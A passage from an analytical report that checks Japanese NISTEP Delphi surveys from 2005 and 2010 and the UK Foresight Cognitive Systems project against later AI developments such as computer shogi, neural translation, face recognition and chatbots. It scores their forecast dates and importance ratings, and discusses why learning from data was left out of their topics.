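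In the second round, 86 people answered the question about "software capable of beating a professional shogi champion". Two (2%) claimed high expertise, 12% moderate and 86% low. NISTEP's low category was also open to people with a strong interest but no specialist knowledge.

None of the 86 rated the topic's importance to Japan as high. Eleven per cent chose "moderate", 83% "low" and 6% "none". To get the importance index, NISTEP counted each "high" as 100, each "moderate" as 50, each "low" as 25 and each "none" as 0, and took the average:

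(0 × 100 + 11 × 50 + 83 × 25 + 6 × 0) ÷ 100 = 26.25

NISTEP rounded this to 26, the lowest score of the 75 information topics. The average was 54. A network that protects private data from malicious hackers scored highest, at 93, because 86% of its respondents rated it "high", 13% "moderate" and 1% "low".

The scale is uneven. Moving one respondent from "moderate" to "high" adds twice as much as moving one from "low" to "moderate", so the index depends heavily on how many people choose "high". The questionnaire defined "moderate" as "important" and "low" as "somewhat important". A topic that everyone rated "important" would therefore score 50, and even shogi's 26 means that most respondents thought it mattered a little.

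In the first round, 5% rated shogi "high" and 25% "moderate", which gave an index of 31. Nobody rated it "high" in the second round, either because those respondents had reconsidered after seeing the other answers or because they had dropped out. Of the two experts, one chose "moderate" and the other "low". Most respondents (68%) said the government didn't need to be involved at all in achieving the technology, but 87% thought Japan was the leading country.

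Their forecast for technological realization was 2017. Only 3% said that it would never happen, and another 6% didn't know.

In the spring of 2013, five shogi professionals each played one game against a different program. The programs won three games, lost one and drew one. On 30 March, Ponanza, written by Issei Yamamoto, beat Shinichi Sato, the first time a program had defeated an active male professional in a formal game without a handicap. Three weeks later GPS Shogi, a University of Tokyo program running on nearly 700 computers, beat Hiroyuki Miura, who played in the top league. Neither man held a title at the time, so these results satisfy the topic only if "champion" means a strong professional.

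A reigning champion lost to Ponanza in 2017, the year the survey had given. Amahiko Sato, who isn't related to Shinichi, held the title of Meijin, the oldest in shogi. He lost both his games against the program, on 1 April and 20 May.

Some of that accuracy is luck. In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association, which runs the professional game, barred its players from facing programs in public without permission. The date of a match with a champion therefore depended on the association's approval as well as the programs' strength. In 2015 the Information Processing Society of Japan ended its own project to defeat a top professional, saying that programs had in all likelihood already caught up. If a champion had accepted a serious match two years earlier, the forecast might have been a couple of years late instead of exact, which would still have been good.

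### How the winning programs learned

A conventional shogi program looks ahead through many possible moves and then scores the positions it reaches using a formula called an evaluation function. The function might give points for a rook and a few more for a safe king. For years programmers chose these point values themselves and adjusted them by trial and error, which took a lot of time and required a good understanding of shogi.

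In June 2005, a month after the survey came out, the chemist Kunihito Hoki released a free program called Bonanza that set the numbers in its evaluation function automatically. Hoki gave it tens of thousands of recorded games between strong players. For each position, the program compared the move the player had chosen with the other legal moves. If the evaluation function scored another move higher, the program changed the numbers slightly so that the player's move would score better. It repeated this over the whole collection until its choices resembled those of strong players.

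Bonanza won the world computer shogi championship in 2006 at its first attempt. Hoki later published the program's code, and other programmers adopted the method. The programs that beat professionals in 2013 had learned in broadly this way. Yamamoto later also trained Ponanza on its own games, using the results of deeper searches to correct its quick evaluations of positions, so that it could improve beyond the players it had first imitated.

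The version of Ponanza that beat the Meijin used machine learning but not deep learning. Its evaluation function had a very large number of adjustable values but no stack of layers. Deep learning reached the top level of shogi in December 2017 with DeepMind's AlphaZero. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and won 90 of 100 games against elmo, that year's computer champion.

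The survey was right about the year for the shogi topic but wrong about the mechanism. The information panel had put the topic in an area called "high-productivity computing", alongside a peer-to-peer supercomputer, a cluster of 100,000 processors and a machine about 10,000 times as powerful as Japan's fastest. This suggests that the panel expected raw computing power to win the game, as it had with Deep Blue. Computing power did help, and GPS Shogi's 700 computers are some evidence for the panel's view, but extra speed only lets a program look further ahead. The program still has to evaluate the positions it finds, and in the successful programs that evaluation came from data.

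Respondents could easily defend the importance score of 26. NISTEP asked how much the topic mattered to Japan, and beating a shogi champion doesn't make anyone healthier or safer. Most people would want a ministry to choose a secure network over a shogi victory. The counterargument is that a game is an easy way to test a general method. A program that learns to judge positions from examples is evidence that programs could learn other kinds of judgement, and DeepMind went from board games to problems in science. But the topic mentioned only the victory. A respondent who expected it to come from faster computers had little reason to see anything more in it, so the low score follows naturally from the mistake about mechanism.

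### Low scores for writing and pictures

After shogi, the lowest-rated topic in the information field was a system that presents music and pictures to suit a description, which scored 30. Robots that play sports such as table tennis scored 33, and composing stories from facts scored 34. Including shogi, four of the six lowest-rated topics were things that programs now do, or are learning to do, through training. Producing text and pictures on request has since become one of the main uses of AI.

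The difference is smaller across all 23 qualifying topics, which averaged 49, against 57 for the other 52. Part of the gap comes from the ten information security topics, which averaged 75. Without them, the averages are 47 and 53. The translating telephone did well at 63, and software that builds applications scored 57, slightly above average. The respondents valued some of what AI would later do, particularly practical tools, but gave low marks to abilities that looked like entertainment.

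Software that does half the work of a judge or lawyer fits that explanation poorly, since it is plainly practical. It scored 42, and none of its 98 respondents rated it "high". Perhaps they doubted that Japan had much to gain from it. They expected ten years to pass between realization and application, among the longest gaps in the field, and many thought regulations would have to change first.

Feedback between rounds widened the gap between the eleven topics in the table and the six that ended up at the top of the field. All eleven scored lower in the second round, although the question-answering topic lost only one point. The share of respondents who rated object recognition "high" fell from 26% to 9%. The top six all gained, with the hacker-proof network rising from 86 to 93 and detecting viruses on the internet's main lines from 77 to 88. Respondents tended to move toward the majority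 answer, whether that was "high" or "moderate". Many ordinary topics lost points too, so the effect wasn't specific to AI. But for anyone looking for early signs of a breakthrough, the minority who rated a topic "high" may have been the most useful people to hear from.

Nine of the ten highest-rated information topics concerned security, disasters, health or safe food. Tadao Saito, an engineer at a Toyota research company who chaired the information panel, found this depressing. In his commentary on the results for NISTEP, he asked whether it meant that "our society has lost the ability to dream" or only that people lacked imagination. The ratings fit the public mood at the time. In the same project, 4,310 people ranked their needs on a website, and NISTEP reports that "living without worries" came first among their wishes for a richer life.

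### Artificial intelligence as a metaphor

Saito also briefly discussed topics that use the brain as a metaphor, arguing that when people want a machine that doesn't exist yet, they describe it by comparing it with something that does. Before there were aeroplanes, they might have spoken of a "machine that flies like a bird". The phrase "artificial intelligence" similarly describes a machine by comparing it with the brain.

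According to Saito, the problem was that respondents understood such topics in two ways. Some thought the aim was to study the physiology of the brain and build something similar, while others thought it was to make computers do more advanced things by any means. People with different goals in mind will naturally give different dates. Saito expected the topics to become more technical as research advanced.

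The results support this warning. Topics that required a direct connection to the brain or an understanding of it got late dates. Reading information recorded in a brain was forecast for 2027, and discovering how a brain could take in information without sight or hearing for 2031. Topics that described only a function, such as recognising objects or composing stories, mostly got dates before 2016. The wording of an AI topic could therefore move its forecast by more than ten years.

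The topic on machine-created ideas combined the two aims, requiring both models of human creativity and intuition and new ideas that prove useful. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found its improvements by having language models propose changes to programs, testing the results automatically and building on the best ones, without anyone first working out how human intuition operates. Respondents gave a good date for the useful ideas, but they had to accept the panel's assumption that these would come from models of human creativity and intuition. Eight per cent thought the topic would never be realized, down from 19% in the first round.

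Saito came close to describing machine learning when he mentioned the hope for devices that would work without "computer-type programs" and behave more like a brain. Artificial neural networks partly fit that description. But he didn't explain in this passage how such a device would acquire its abilities, and he didn't discuss training on examples as an alternative to copying the brain or programming the functions by hand.

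### Where the panel expected the abilities to come from

None of the 75 information topics mentions learning from data as the way to reach its goal. Several hint at other approaches. The topic on judges and lawyers specifies "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The object-recognition topic refers to "accumulating human cognitive knowledge". In the language of 2005, that phrase more naturally suggests a store of facts about what buildings, people and cars look like, though it could also cover a collection of labelled photographs, since each label records a human judgement. The software topic describes assembling applications from ready-made components.

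The wording doesn't prove that nobody on the panel knew about machine learning. The organisers had told the panels to leave development stages out of the topics, and a short topic has little room for a method. Many of the 75 topics mention no mechanism. Still, the panel did name expert systems, grid technology, quantum encryption and gravitational waves. If its members had thought of learning from data as the common route to speech, vision and translation, we might expect them to have said so in at least one topic.

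The effect of this omission is clearer when the topics are viewed together. The panel spread the eleven topics in the table over five areas: high-productivity computing, support for human thinking, human interfaces, software for large networks, and new principles for information. The technologies shared a method, and progress on one often helped the others. For instance, networks similar to those that improved translation later wrote text and software. A ministry reading the results, however, would have seen separate technologies with separate dates and importance scores. An area called "software that learns from examples" would have let respondents rate the shared method. NISTEP asked them to judge how much each area contributed to other fields, so the questionnaire already had a suitable place for that rating.

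### The search for fast-growing research

In its summary of the project, NISTEP said that the Delphi survey dealt mainly with applied technology and didn't do enough to find early signs of progress in basic research. It also admitted that the method tends to obscure the far-sighted answers of a few experts, a weakness Yokoo later pointed out. The organisers therefore added other studies, including 85 scenarios by individual specialists whom their peers had nominated, and a search, independent of any panel's choice of topics, for fast-growing research areas.

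NISTEP's *Comprehensive Analysis of Science and Technology Benchmarking and Foresight* (2005) explains how the search worked. The analysts began with the most-cited 1% of papers in each of 22 fields for every year from 1997 to 2002, about 45,000 papers. They then grouped papers that later papers often cited together, since such papers probably deal with related problems. This gave 5,221 small clusters, which the analysts combined into 679 research areas. They kept the 153 areas that contained more than one cluster with a rapidly growing number of citing papers, and specialists helped to name and describe them.

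Grouping papers by their citations could in principle have caught what the information panel missed, because it doesn't depend on whether a committee finds a subject promising. The number of areas alone doesn't settle whether machine learning was among the 153. The method may have had trouble detecting it, because citation databases of the time covered journals much better than conferences, where computer scientists published much of their best work. The set of papers also ended in 2002, four years before interest in deep networks revived.

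Even if the method had picked up machine learning, an analyst might have had no reason to single out deep networks. The fast-growing work in those years included statistical methods such as support vector machines, which learn to sort examples into categories without many layers. The broader finding would still have been useful to a ministry, because labelled data and people trained in statistics were worth paying for whichever kind of learning program succeeded.

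## Japan's 2010 survey: no topic mentioned artificial intelligence

Japan's ninth survey was published in March 2010 and covered the period to 2040. Hinton and his colleagues had revived interest in deep networks four years earlier, and Google's translation service already learned from large collections of translated text. Yet none of the survey's 832 topics mentioned artificial intelligence. Either the experts failed to anticipate AI, or they anticipated it but no longer used the term.

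### The count from 1987 to 2025

The keyword search by Kishimoto and Tomizawa found 122 AI topics in all, spread very unevenly over nine surveys.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics with "AI" | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The only topic that mentioned AI in 2005 was the emotion chip, which appeared for the third and last time. Its importance score had dropped another ten points since 2001, to 49. AI returned in 2015 with six topics, including a machine that follows what people say and joins in the conversation, which scored 72, and an AI sports referee, which scored 54.

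Kishimoto and Tomizawa explain the 2001 topics as late products of the boom that began around 1980, and they explain the rest of the series the same way. The number of topics mentioning AI follows each boom by a few years, so they attribute the rise from 2015 to a new boom that began around 2010. They had already found that mentions of AI in the government's white papers on science and technology followed the same booms.

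The timing of the 2010 survey may explain why no topic mentioned artificial intelligence. The first topics came from a preliminary study in the year to March 2009. The panels revised them in September and October 2009, and the questionnaire went out that November. The panels finished just before the new AI boom began, and three years before a deep network won the ImageNet contest.

But this account explains how often panels wrote "AI" by AI's popularity, which the white papers also measure. It doesn't show whether the panels had stopped expecting machines to translate, recognise faces or hold a conversation, so we have to read the topics to find out.

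### Twelve panels without names

Japan's science plans of 2001 and 2006 concentrated research policy on eight fields, such as life science and information technology. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), the project's summary report, expected the next plan to start from problems instead. The population had begun to shrink, growth was slow, and politicians wanted research to help with both problems and with climate change. The ninth survey was therefore mission-oriented.

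The survey's organisers began with four grand challenges: making Japan a leading player in science and technology, growing sustainably through "green innovation", becoming a model for healthy ageing, and keeping daily life secure. Four preliminary panels, which included people from the humanities and social sciences, turned these aims into 24 critical issues. Twelve more panels, totalling 135 experts, then wrote the topics with those issues in mind.

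For the first time in forty years, the panels had numbers instead of the names of fields. NISTEP's full report in Japanese explains that a panel called "information" would know the limits of its discussion before it began. But the organisers couldn't recruit members without some idea of the subject, so they gave each panel a provisional theme and let the members define its scope. Panel 1 settled on electronics and communications, panel 2 on information technology, panel 4 on medicine and panel 10 on manufacturing. The design was less radical than it sounds, because the old fields are easy to recognise in these subjects.

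The rules for choosing topics probably mattered more than the missing names. Panels were to concentrate on technologies that would help solve global or national problems and, as far as possible, to describe even basic technologies in situations where people would use them. If two panels chose similar topics, the organisers kept both, because they cared more about covering subjects of high interest than about listing every important technology. A missing topic is therefore weaker evidence that the panels overlooked a technology than it would be in a survey that aimed for complete coverage.

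The organisers also replaced the old question about importance. Respondents now said whether a topic was important to both Japan and the world, important especially to Japan, important especially to other countries, or of low importance. These answers don't produce an importance index, so the nearest substitute is the share of respondents who chose "low".

### How a method can fall between problems

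A mission-oriented panel considering missing persons might ask for cameras that can pick out a face in a crowd. If it were considering online abuse, it might ask for software that spots insults, and for loneliness, a robot to talk to. Engineers could build the software for all three by training it on examples, but the panel treats training only as a means to each end, and nobody is responsible for counting its uses. The rule about describing basic technologies in use adds to the problem by encouraging a panel to write down the application and leave out the method.

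Still, the same process produced topics on other general methods. Panel 1 listed a "versatile" quantum computer that could run various algorithms, which respondents expected in 2032, and a supercomputer 100,000 times as powerful as those of the day. Neither topic mentions a social problem. Panel 9 dealt entirely with fundamental technologies such as materials and measurement. In the preliminary study, the panels could link only about half of the topics to any of the 24 critical issues. The design made general methods easier to leave out, but a panel could have written a topic on learning from data if it thought the subject deserved one.

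### AI topics without the label

NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) lists the topics in English with their dates and ratings. Panels 1, 2, 4 and 10 had 307 topics in total. Roughly 25 of these meet the test applied to the 2005 survey, which is that leading products now perform the topic's main function with software trained on data. About fifteen of them are in panel 2, where they make up 20% of the 76 topics, compared with 31% for the information field in 2005.

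Some of these topics are easy to miss. Panel 2 included software that checks whether a service obeys each country's laws, and panel 10 included automatic monitoring to keep children safe online. Panel 4 included predicting illness from molecular data and old check-up results. No topic in panels 1, 2 or 4 mentions data mining by name. The closest is a service that creates new information from existing services' data, which panel 2's respondents expected in 2020.

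Eight topics have a clear enough function to score. The table uses the same lenient and strict readings as the 2005 table. "Social realization", the survey's term for social application, meant use in Japan.

| Topic | Forecast: technological / social | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Rated "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out one person's face in a crowd | 2015 / 2022 | 2014: Facebook's DeepFace matches faces almost as well as people do (+1) | 2017: police in South Wales make an arrest using live face recognition (−2) | 8% |
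| An "artificial agent" that detects libel and prompts people to stop | 2018 / 2025 | 2017: Google's Perspective scores comments for abuse (+1) | 2019: Instagram warns users before they post an insult (−1) | 13% |
| Films by ordinary people that look like live action | 2019 / 2027 | 2024: OpenAI's Sora makes realistic clips from a description (−5) | 2025 at the earliest: Google's Veo 3 adds speech and sound (−6 or worse) | 51% |
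| Translation that automatically learns languages, names and cultural background | 2020 / 2029 | 2016: Google adopts neural networks for translation (+4) | 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 translates and explains cultural references (−3) | 5% |
| Writing the script of an existing film by watching it | 2020 / 2030 | 2015: research networks describe short film clips (+5) | 2024 at the earliest: Google's Gemini 1.5 analyses a 44-minute silent film (−4 or worse) | 62% |
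| A robot companion that holds everyday conversations | 2021 / 2030 | 2015: SoftBank sells its talking robot Pepper to the public (+6) | 2024: ElliQ, a companion for older people, gains a language model (−3) | 39% |
| A car that takes passengers to the destination they enter | 2021 / 2035 | 2015: Google's car carries a blind man alone (+6) | 2020: Waymo opens driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix (+1) | 28% |
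| Halving the human part in building very large software | 2022 / 2031 | 2025: coding agents build and test whole applications (−3) | No agreed measure of the human part by late 2026 (−4 or worse) | 4% |

The median timing error is +2.5 years on the lenient reading and −3 on the strict one. For six of the eight topics, the forecast falls between the two events or within a year of the nearer one. The strict median was about −8 in 2005, but eight topics are too few to show that respondents had become better at forecasting since then. Even so, these dates would not have badly misled a ministry.

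The libel topic was a particularly good forecast. The panel imagined an agent that makes people aware of the problem so that they correct their own behaviour, and Instagram's warning does almost exactly that. The forecast for films was much too early. Its wording suggests that the panel expected better computer graphics and software for creating virtual actors, whereas Sora learned from recorded video and doesn't need anyone to build an actor first.

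The forecast for household robots is harder to score. Respondents expected a robot that supports people in ordinary homes, for example with housework, by 2018. A generous assessor could say that robot vacuum cleaners met that description when they went on sale in 2002, eight years before the survey. The forecast would be much too early if the topic meant a machine that cooks, tidies and helps an elderly person out of bed.

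Respondents expected self-driving cars later than in the 2005 survey, with the two dates moving from 2016 and 2026 to 2021 and 2035. Across the eight topics in the table, the two dates are nine years apart on average, compared with about seven years for the information field in 2005. The gap was growing while software companies were learning to put new models into products within a year or two.

### Where the topics mention learning

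Of the 231 topics in panels 1, 2 and 4, only the translation topic describes a machine as learning. It passes the mechanism test, but translation services already used the method, so it was hardly a prediction.

Panel 2's other translation topic describes a body of multilingual knowledge that accumulates automatically from books, newspapers, broadcasts and academic papers on websites around the world, for use in simultaneous translation. Respondents expected this in 2020. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained on web pages, books and Wikipedia, which could translate to some extent although it wasn't built specifically for translation. The panel had identified much of the raw material for large language models, and respondents had the right year. But the topic mentions only translation, not the possibility that a system trained on such text might also answer questions or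 write programs.

### What respondents thought important

On average, 21% of respondents rated a panel 2 topic "low". The practical AI topics did much better, with only 4% giving this rating to the tool for building large software, 5% to translation and 8% to face recognition. The ratings for translation and software were also better than the middling scores that similar topics received in 2005.

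As in 2005, topics that looked like entertainment did badly. Writing a script from a film had the fourth-highest share of "low" ratings in the panel, behind avatars that sign contracts and pay tax, the mechanisms of telepathy and the sixth sense, and virtual worlds such as Second Life. Respondents understandably saw little national benefit in scripts for old films, but a machine that can write one has to follow speech, recognise objects and work out what people are doing, abilities that are useful almost everywhere.

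Respondents who claimed high expertise were less dismissive. Among these specialists, 35% rated the script topic "low", compared with 62% of all respondents. The figures were 21% and 51% for realistic films, and 28% and 39% for the conversational robot. These gaps are weak evidence that the specialists saw something the others missed, because there were only about two dozen specialists for each topic and people tend to value what they work on. Specialists were also less likely to rate the Second Life topic "low" (39% compared with 64%), but Second Life never became the social infrastructure that the topic described.

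High ratings didn't guarantee a topic a place among the survey's priorities. Respondents first chose up to two key areas from their own panel's list and then up to five topics that would advance each one. In answer to a separate question, they each named up to three topics that would help the environment while allowing sustainable development. Together they named 649 of the 832 topics. NISTEP's final list had 120 priority entries, 90 of them on energy, resources and the environment.

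None of the eight topics in the table made the list. Automatic driving did appear on it, but as a special lane that would triple the efficiency of motorways, a topic NISTEP filed under energy and the environment. Because of the mission, the same technology counted as a priority when it was tied to a national problem, but not when the topic was only a car that would take people where they wanted to go.

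NISTEP also used the survey to describe society in around 2025. People would have diagnostic technology in their daily lives, choose between kinds of energy, and be starting to cope with disasters caused by environmental change. Information technology would be the base for progress in energy and health, which is a fair description of its role. But NISTEP did not list machines that converse, write or program among the main features of 2025. That omission is a clearer failure to judge importance than any of the individual ratings.

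### How much of the gap is vocabulary

To estimate how much of the absence of "AI" is a matter of wording, we listed twelve things a reader today would expect to find under that term and looked for each in the four panels. Eight appear in some form: translation, face recognition, interpreting film, conversation, building software, making realistic film, driving and predicting illness. Four are missing: writing original text, proving mathematical theorems, a single system that can do many different tasks, and learning from data as a technology in its own right. By this count, wording accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and the rest is subjects the panels did not cover.

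The proportions depend on which items are counted. A generous reader might also count panel 1's topic on computing that imitates living organisms, which respondents expected in 2025. It covers how organisms gather, process and store information, so it could include neural networks, but it doesn't mention learning. Counting it would raise the vocabulary share to three-quarters.

The missing items matter more than their number suggests because, as in 2005, a ministry reading the topics would have had no reason to think that one kind of research could improve both translation and face recognition, let alone that the same system might eventually do both.

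In NISTEP's English version, four of panel 2's topics refer to "agents", meaning software that acts with some independence. With "agent" added, the keyword search would therefore have found more topics in the 2010 survey than the single AI topic of 2005. Searching for "intelligence" would have been misleading, because the topics in panel 2's "intelligence support" area were about helping people who cannot see, hear or speak, and about how the brain stores memories.

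### Was AI simply out of fashion?

The keyword count fell almost entirely before the new design. It had dropped from 14 to 1 by 2005, when the subcommittees still had ordinary field names. If panels in 2010 had used the term at the 2005 rate, we would expect it in one of the 832 topics, and chance alone would produce zero more than a third of the time. We can therefore infer almost nothing about mission-oriented foresight from the drop from one to zero.

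The importance scores also suggest that AI had become less fashionable. Nine AI topics appeared in both the 1987 and 1992 surveys, and seven of them lost points, according to Kishimoto and Tomizawa's figures. Robots for work in space fell from 90 to 82, safer take-off and landing from 89 to 81, AI that mimics thought from 77 to 69, and an automated secretary from 61 to 53. Respondents may have marked other topics down too, but these declines are what we would expect if people were losing confidence in AI. Later panels had good reason to describe a useful machine without calling it AI.

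The "AI" label going out of fashion can't explain every topic that disappeared, because some topics were already worded without it in 2005. That year's list included machines that compose stories, do half of a lawyer's work, beat a shogi champion and produce useful ideas. In 2010, panels 1, 2, 4 and 10 had no equivalent topics. The nearest was a system that would not write stories itself but would record the thinking of an excellent novelist or researcher so that others could inherit it. Of the respondents, 23% thought this would never be possible.

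The mission-oriented design is a plausible cause of this change. Passing on skills is a concern for a country with an ageing workforce, but a story-writing machine or a shogi program doesn't solve any national problem. The panels' membership had also changed, and a different dozen people might have written a different list under either design. The 2005 information panel had not made learning from data a topic either, so the new design can't have been the original reason for leaving it out.

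## UK Foresight's Cognitive Systems project, 2002–2003

Between Japan's 2001 and 2005 surveys, Britain's Foresight programme had brain scientists and computer scientists write long reviews of their fields. It used no Delphi survey, list of topics or ratings. The specialists had room to explain how a technology would work, so their reviews should have a better mechanism score than the Japanese surveys.

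The Office of Science and Technology, which ran Foresight, started the Cognitive Systems project in April 2002 and presented the findings in November 2003. According to a review written a year later (Foresight, 2004), it was the first project after an overhaul of the programme, and nobody prescribed a method. The project had a budget of £250,000 but had cost £355,000 by the end of 2004. Sir John Taylor, who oversaw the research councils that distribute public research money, directed the project and wanted to know whether the two communities should start working together. The project's official page, *Cognitive systems* (2003), lists a vision for both fields 10 to 20 years ahead as one of the aims.

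The participants defined cognitive systems as natural or artificial systems that process information, including those that perceive, learn, reason, make decisions, communicate and act. Much of this is AI, but the project avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Tarassenko and Morris, its two scientific coordinators, write in their introduction to *How to Design a Cognitive System* (2005) that this was "no accident". Japan's panels were dropping the term at about the same time.

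### Eleven reviews by specialists

Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, coordinated the physical sciences, and Richard Morris, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh, coordinated the life sciences. Participants in early workshops chose the subjects of eleven reviews, which were later published as a book, *Cognitive systems* (Morris, Tarassenko and Kenward, 2005). *Memory, reasoning and learning* (O'Hara, Hall and colleagues, 2006) was one of the four reviews from the computing side. Another, by Jennings, Cohn and colleagues (2006), covered how software agents set goals and make plans.

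| Side | Review | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | Sensory processing | Lionel Tarassenko, Mike Denham |
| Physical sciences | Memory, reasoning and learning | Kieron O'Hara, Wendy Hall, Keith van Rijsbergen, Nigel Shadbolt |
| Physical sciences | Motivation, planning and interaction | Nicholas Jennings, Anthony Cohn and six others |
| Physical sciences | Large-scale, small-scale systems | Jim Austin, Dave Cliff, Robert Ghanea-Hercock, Andy Wright |
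| Life sciences | Learning and memory | Richard Morris and others |
| Life sciences | Speech and language | William Marslen-Wilson |
| Life sciences | Representation | Vincent Walsh, Simon Laughlin |
| Life sciences | Action | Philip Barnard, Peter Redgrave |
| Life sciences | Social cognition | Uta Frith, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore |
| Life sciences | Self-organisation in the nervous system | David Willshaw |
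| Life sciences | Advanced neuroscience technologies | Bashir Ahmed and others |

The reviews led to four "grand challenges", research proposals too ambitious for one team on one grant. They concerned the digital records people keep of their lives, how animals and machines work out where they are, rhythmic activity in the brain, and computer models of how the brain handles speech. Researchers discussed them at a conference in Bristol in September 2003, and three won support. By the launch, 352 experts and other interested people had taken part in the project's workshops and conferences.

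Most of the checkable forecasts are in a twelfth paper, *Applications and Impact* (2003), by Bill Sharpe of the Appliance Studio, a company in Bristol. Sharpe admits he wrote it quickly, with very little chance to consult specialists.

### Learning, computing power and the brain

Foresight's overview of the project, *Where brains meet technology*, said that computers could recognise speech "when properly trained", but that the family dog was better at understanding the words. It said that natural conversation with a machine would not come "simply by throwing computer power at the problem", and that engineers should draw on what scientists were learning about perception, memory and learning in the brain.

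The warning was literally correct, because chatbots needed a new network design and enormous amounts of text as well as computing power. But it was poor guidance, because the organisers also wrote that the challenge was to make better use of computing power, not to supply more of it. Machines became able to converse after companies had supplied vastly more computing power, without anyone first explaining how people understand speech.

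*Sensory processing* (Tarassenko and Denham, 2006), one of the project's own reviews, covers twenty years of artificial vision, hearing and smell. It reports that engineers had done well at recognising objects, tracking movement and transcribing continuous speech from any speaker, using mathematical models with no claim to biological realism, though the results still fell short of natural senses. The speech recognisers of the time were statistical models fitted to recordings, so machine learning was already working without much help from brain science.

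Marslen-Wilson, who wrote the review of human speech, later helped to reverse the project's idea by using a machine to study the brain. *Relating dynamic brain states to dynamic machine states* (Wingfield, Su and colleagues, 2017) compared the brain with a speech recogniser. By then, he and his colleagues noted, machines could recognise speech nearly as well as people, but speech comprehension in the brain remained poorly understood.

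Sharpe gave the most detailed account of computing power, using a 1989 estimate of what the brain does:

10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second

If chips kept improving at their usual pace, a £1,000 PC would reach about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2030. A gaming PC costing a little over £1,000 in 2025 could do about 10¹⁵, but only in the very low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate. In standard arithmetic, it could do about 3 × 10¹³.

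The 2030 date may prove only slightly early, but the target was a bad guide to when machines would become capable. The Toronto team trained its 2012 ImageNet network on two gaming graphics cards with a combined peak of about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, some 3,000 times less than the estimate for the brain. Sharpe had warned that comparisons of raw power were too simple, and thought machines might overtake natural abilities by working differently.

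In the project's best passage on learning, Sharpe wrote that drivers get almost no practice at handling a crash, but an artificial system could learn and tune its control over "millions of hours of simulated and real driving". Elsewhere he pointed out that machines can share code, so one machine's experience can benefit all the others. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 15 billion miles in simulation, which at 30 miles an hour is 500 million hours.

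Sharpe didn't extend the argument to language or pictures, and neither he nor the project's organisers suggested gathering text or photographs for machines to learn from. When the organisers wrote about a flood of data, they meant measurements of the brain, which computer scientists would help to analyse.

### Scoring the applications

Sharpe discussed only kinds of system he thought would undoubtedly start reaching the mainstream within the project's horizon, so a forecast without its own date has a deadline of about 2023. The table also includes two forecasts by Cliff and colleagues, on servers and on the replacement of silicon. The robot forecast comes from a 1998 roadmap for the US Department of Energy, which Sharpe quoted as a good benchmark for expectations.

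| Field | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Networks of tens of thousands of servers supply computing on demand | 2008 | 2006: Amazon starts renting out computing power by the hour |
| Business | Anything with a reason to connect goes online, even a coffee cup | 2023 | 2017: shops sell a heated mug that people control from a phone |
| Transport | Cars on a motorway warn each other of an accident and stop together | 2023 | Many cars brake automatically, but they rely mostly on their own sensors |
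| Health | Implanted chips offer experimental treatments for many cognitive disorders | 2023 | 2018: researchers test a memory device in a small group of people with epilepsy |
| Health | Powered exoskeletons come within range of mainstream use | 2023 | 2014: US regulators clear one for home use, but they remain rare |
| Education | Tutoring programs diagnose what is holding a student back | 2023 | 2023: Khan Academy tests a tutor that runs on GPT-4 |
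| War | A tiny aircraft watches a street unnoticed and tags a suspect vehicle | 2023 | 2012: British soldiers in Afghanistan use a palm-sized helicopter as a lookout |
| Robots | Robots match human dexterity and become as common as PCs | 2020 | Not achieved by late 2026 |
| Computing | Genetically engineered organic materials replace silicon | 2023 | Silicon still dominates |

On a fairly generous reading, four of the nine forecasts came true in time, four didn't, and the aircraft forecast was half right, since the soldiers' helicopter could watch but not tag anything. That is higher than the usual 14% success rate for long-range forecasts, though "experimental treatments" and "a reason to connect" are easy conditions to meet.

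All four misses involve physical equipment, which partly fits Sharpe's list of tasks that are hard for people but easy for computers, and the reverse. He listed chess, logistics and web search as easy for computers, and understanding a scene, understanding language, speech, assembling objects and planning a path across a room as hard. He judged chess and scene understanding better than Japan's 2005 respondents, who expected computers to recognise general objects before they could win at shogi. Since then, training has improved computers' handling of speech, language and pictures much faster than their ability to assemble objects. One likely reason is that the internet had plenty of text and photographs but no comparable store of recordings of robot hands at work.

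For business, Sharpe's main idea was the "Ambient Web", in which everyday objects would depend on intelligence elsewhere on the network, much as they depend on electricity. Voice assistants and chatbots now send requests to distant data centres in this way. He also expected unpleasant surprises from large numbers of interacting software agents, and on 6 May 2010 automated trading contributed to a steep fall and recovery in American share prices within the hour. But he called the bundling of many functions into smartphones "a passing phase" and expected connected jewellery, glasses and watches to replace it. The iPhone came out four years later, and smartphones still combine many functions in one device.

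The health section is mostly about repairing or assisting the brain. It describes implants, feedback from brain activity, and sensors that learn an elderly person's routine and raise the alarm when something changes. Sharpe didn't mention software that reads medical images. By 2016, a Google network could detect diabetic eye disease from such images about as well as specialists. The omission may have come from looking for applications where brain science and computing met.

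Sharpe expected better tutors to rely on detailed models of how people learn, whereas the chatbot tutors of 2023 got most of their ability from training on text. He was more perceptive about exams, arguing that schools would need "radically different notions of assessment" if people always had cognitive aids at hand. Teachers ran into that problem soon after ChatGPT came out.

Sharpe limited his discussion of war to a few American projects, including a desert race for driverless vehicles planned for March 2004. No vehicle in that race got further than about seven miles. Sebastian Thrun won the next race, in 2005, with a car that learned to tell drivable ground from rough ground, and he later led Google's self-driving project. Sharpe also quoted Thrun, but about robots that care for old people.

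The section on companions has held up best. Sharpe worried that companies would manipulate people's emotional responses for profit, and that there would be virtual agents "you might not want your children playing with". In November 2025 Character.AI, an American company whose chatbots play characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with them.

The project covered conversation, vision, driving, tutoring and companionship. Neither Sharpe nor the organisers mentioned machines that write prose or prove theorems. Sharpe noted, however, that engineers were already using genetic algorithms, which vary designs and keep the best, to produce better algorithms. AlphaEvolve combined the same principle with language models in 2025.

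The project has no importance scores, but Sharpe called cognitive systems "the future of systems" and expected them to have profound effects within two decades. He thought they would spread through all digital technology, whereas Japan's panels listed separate products.

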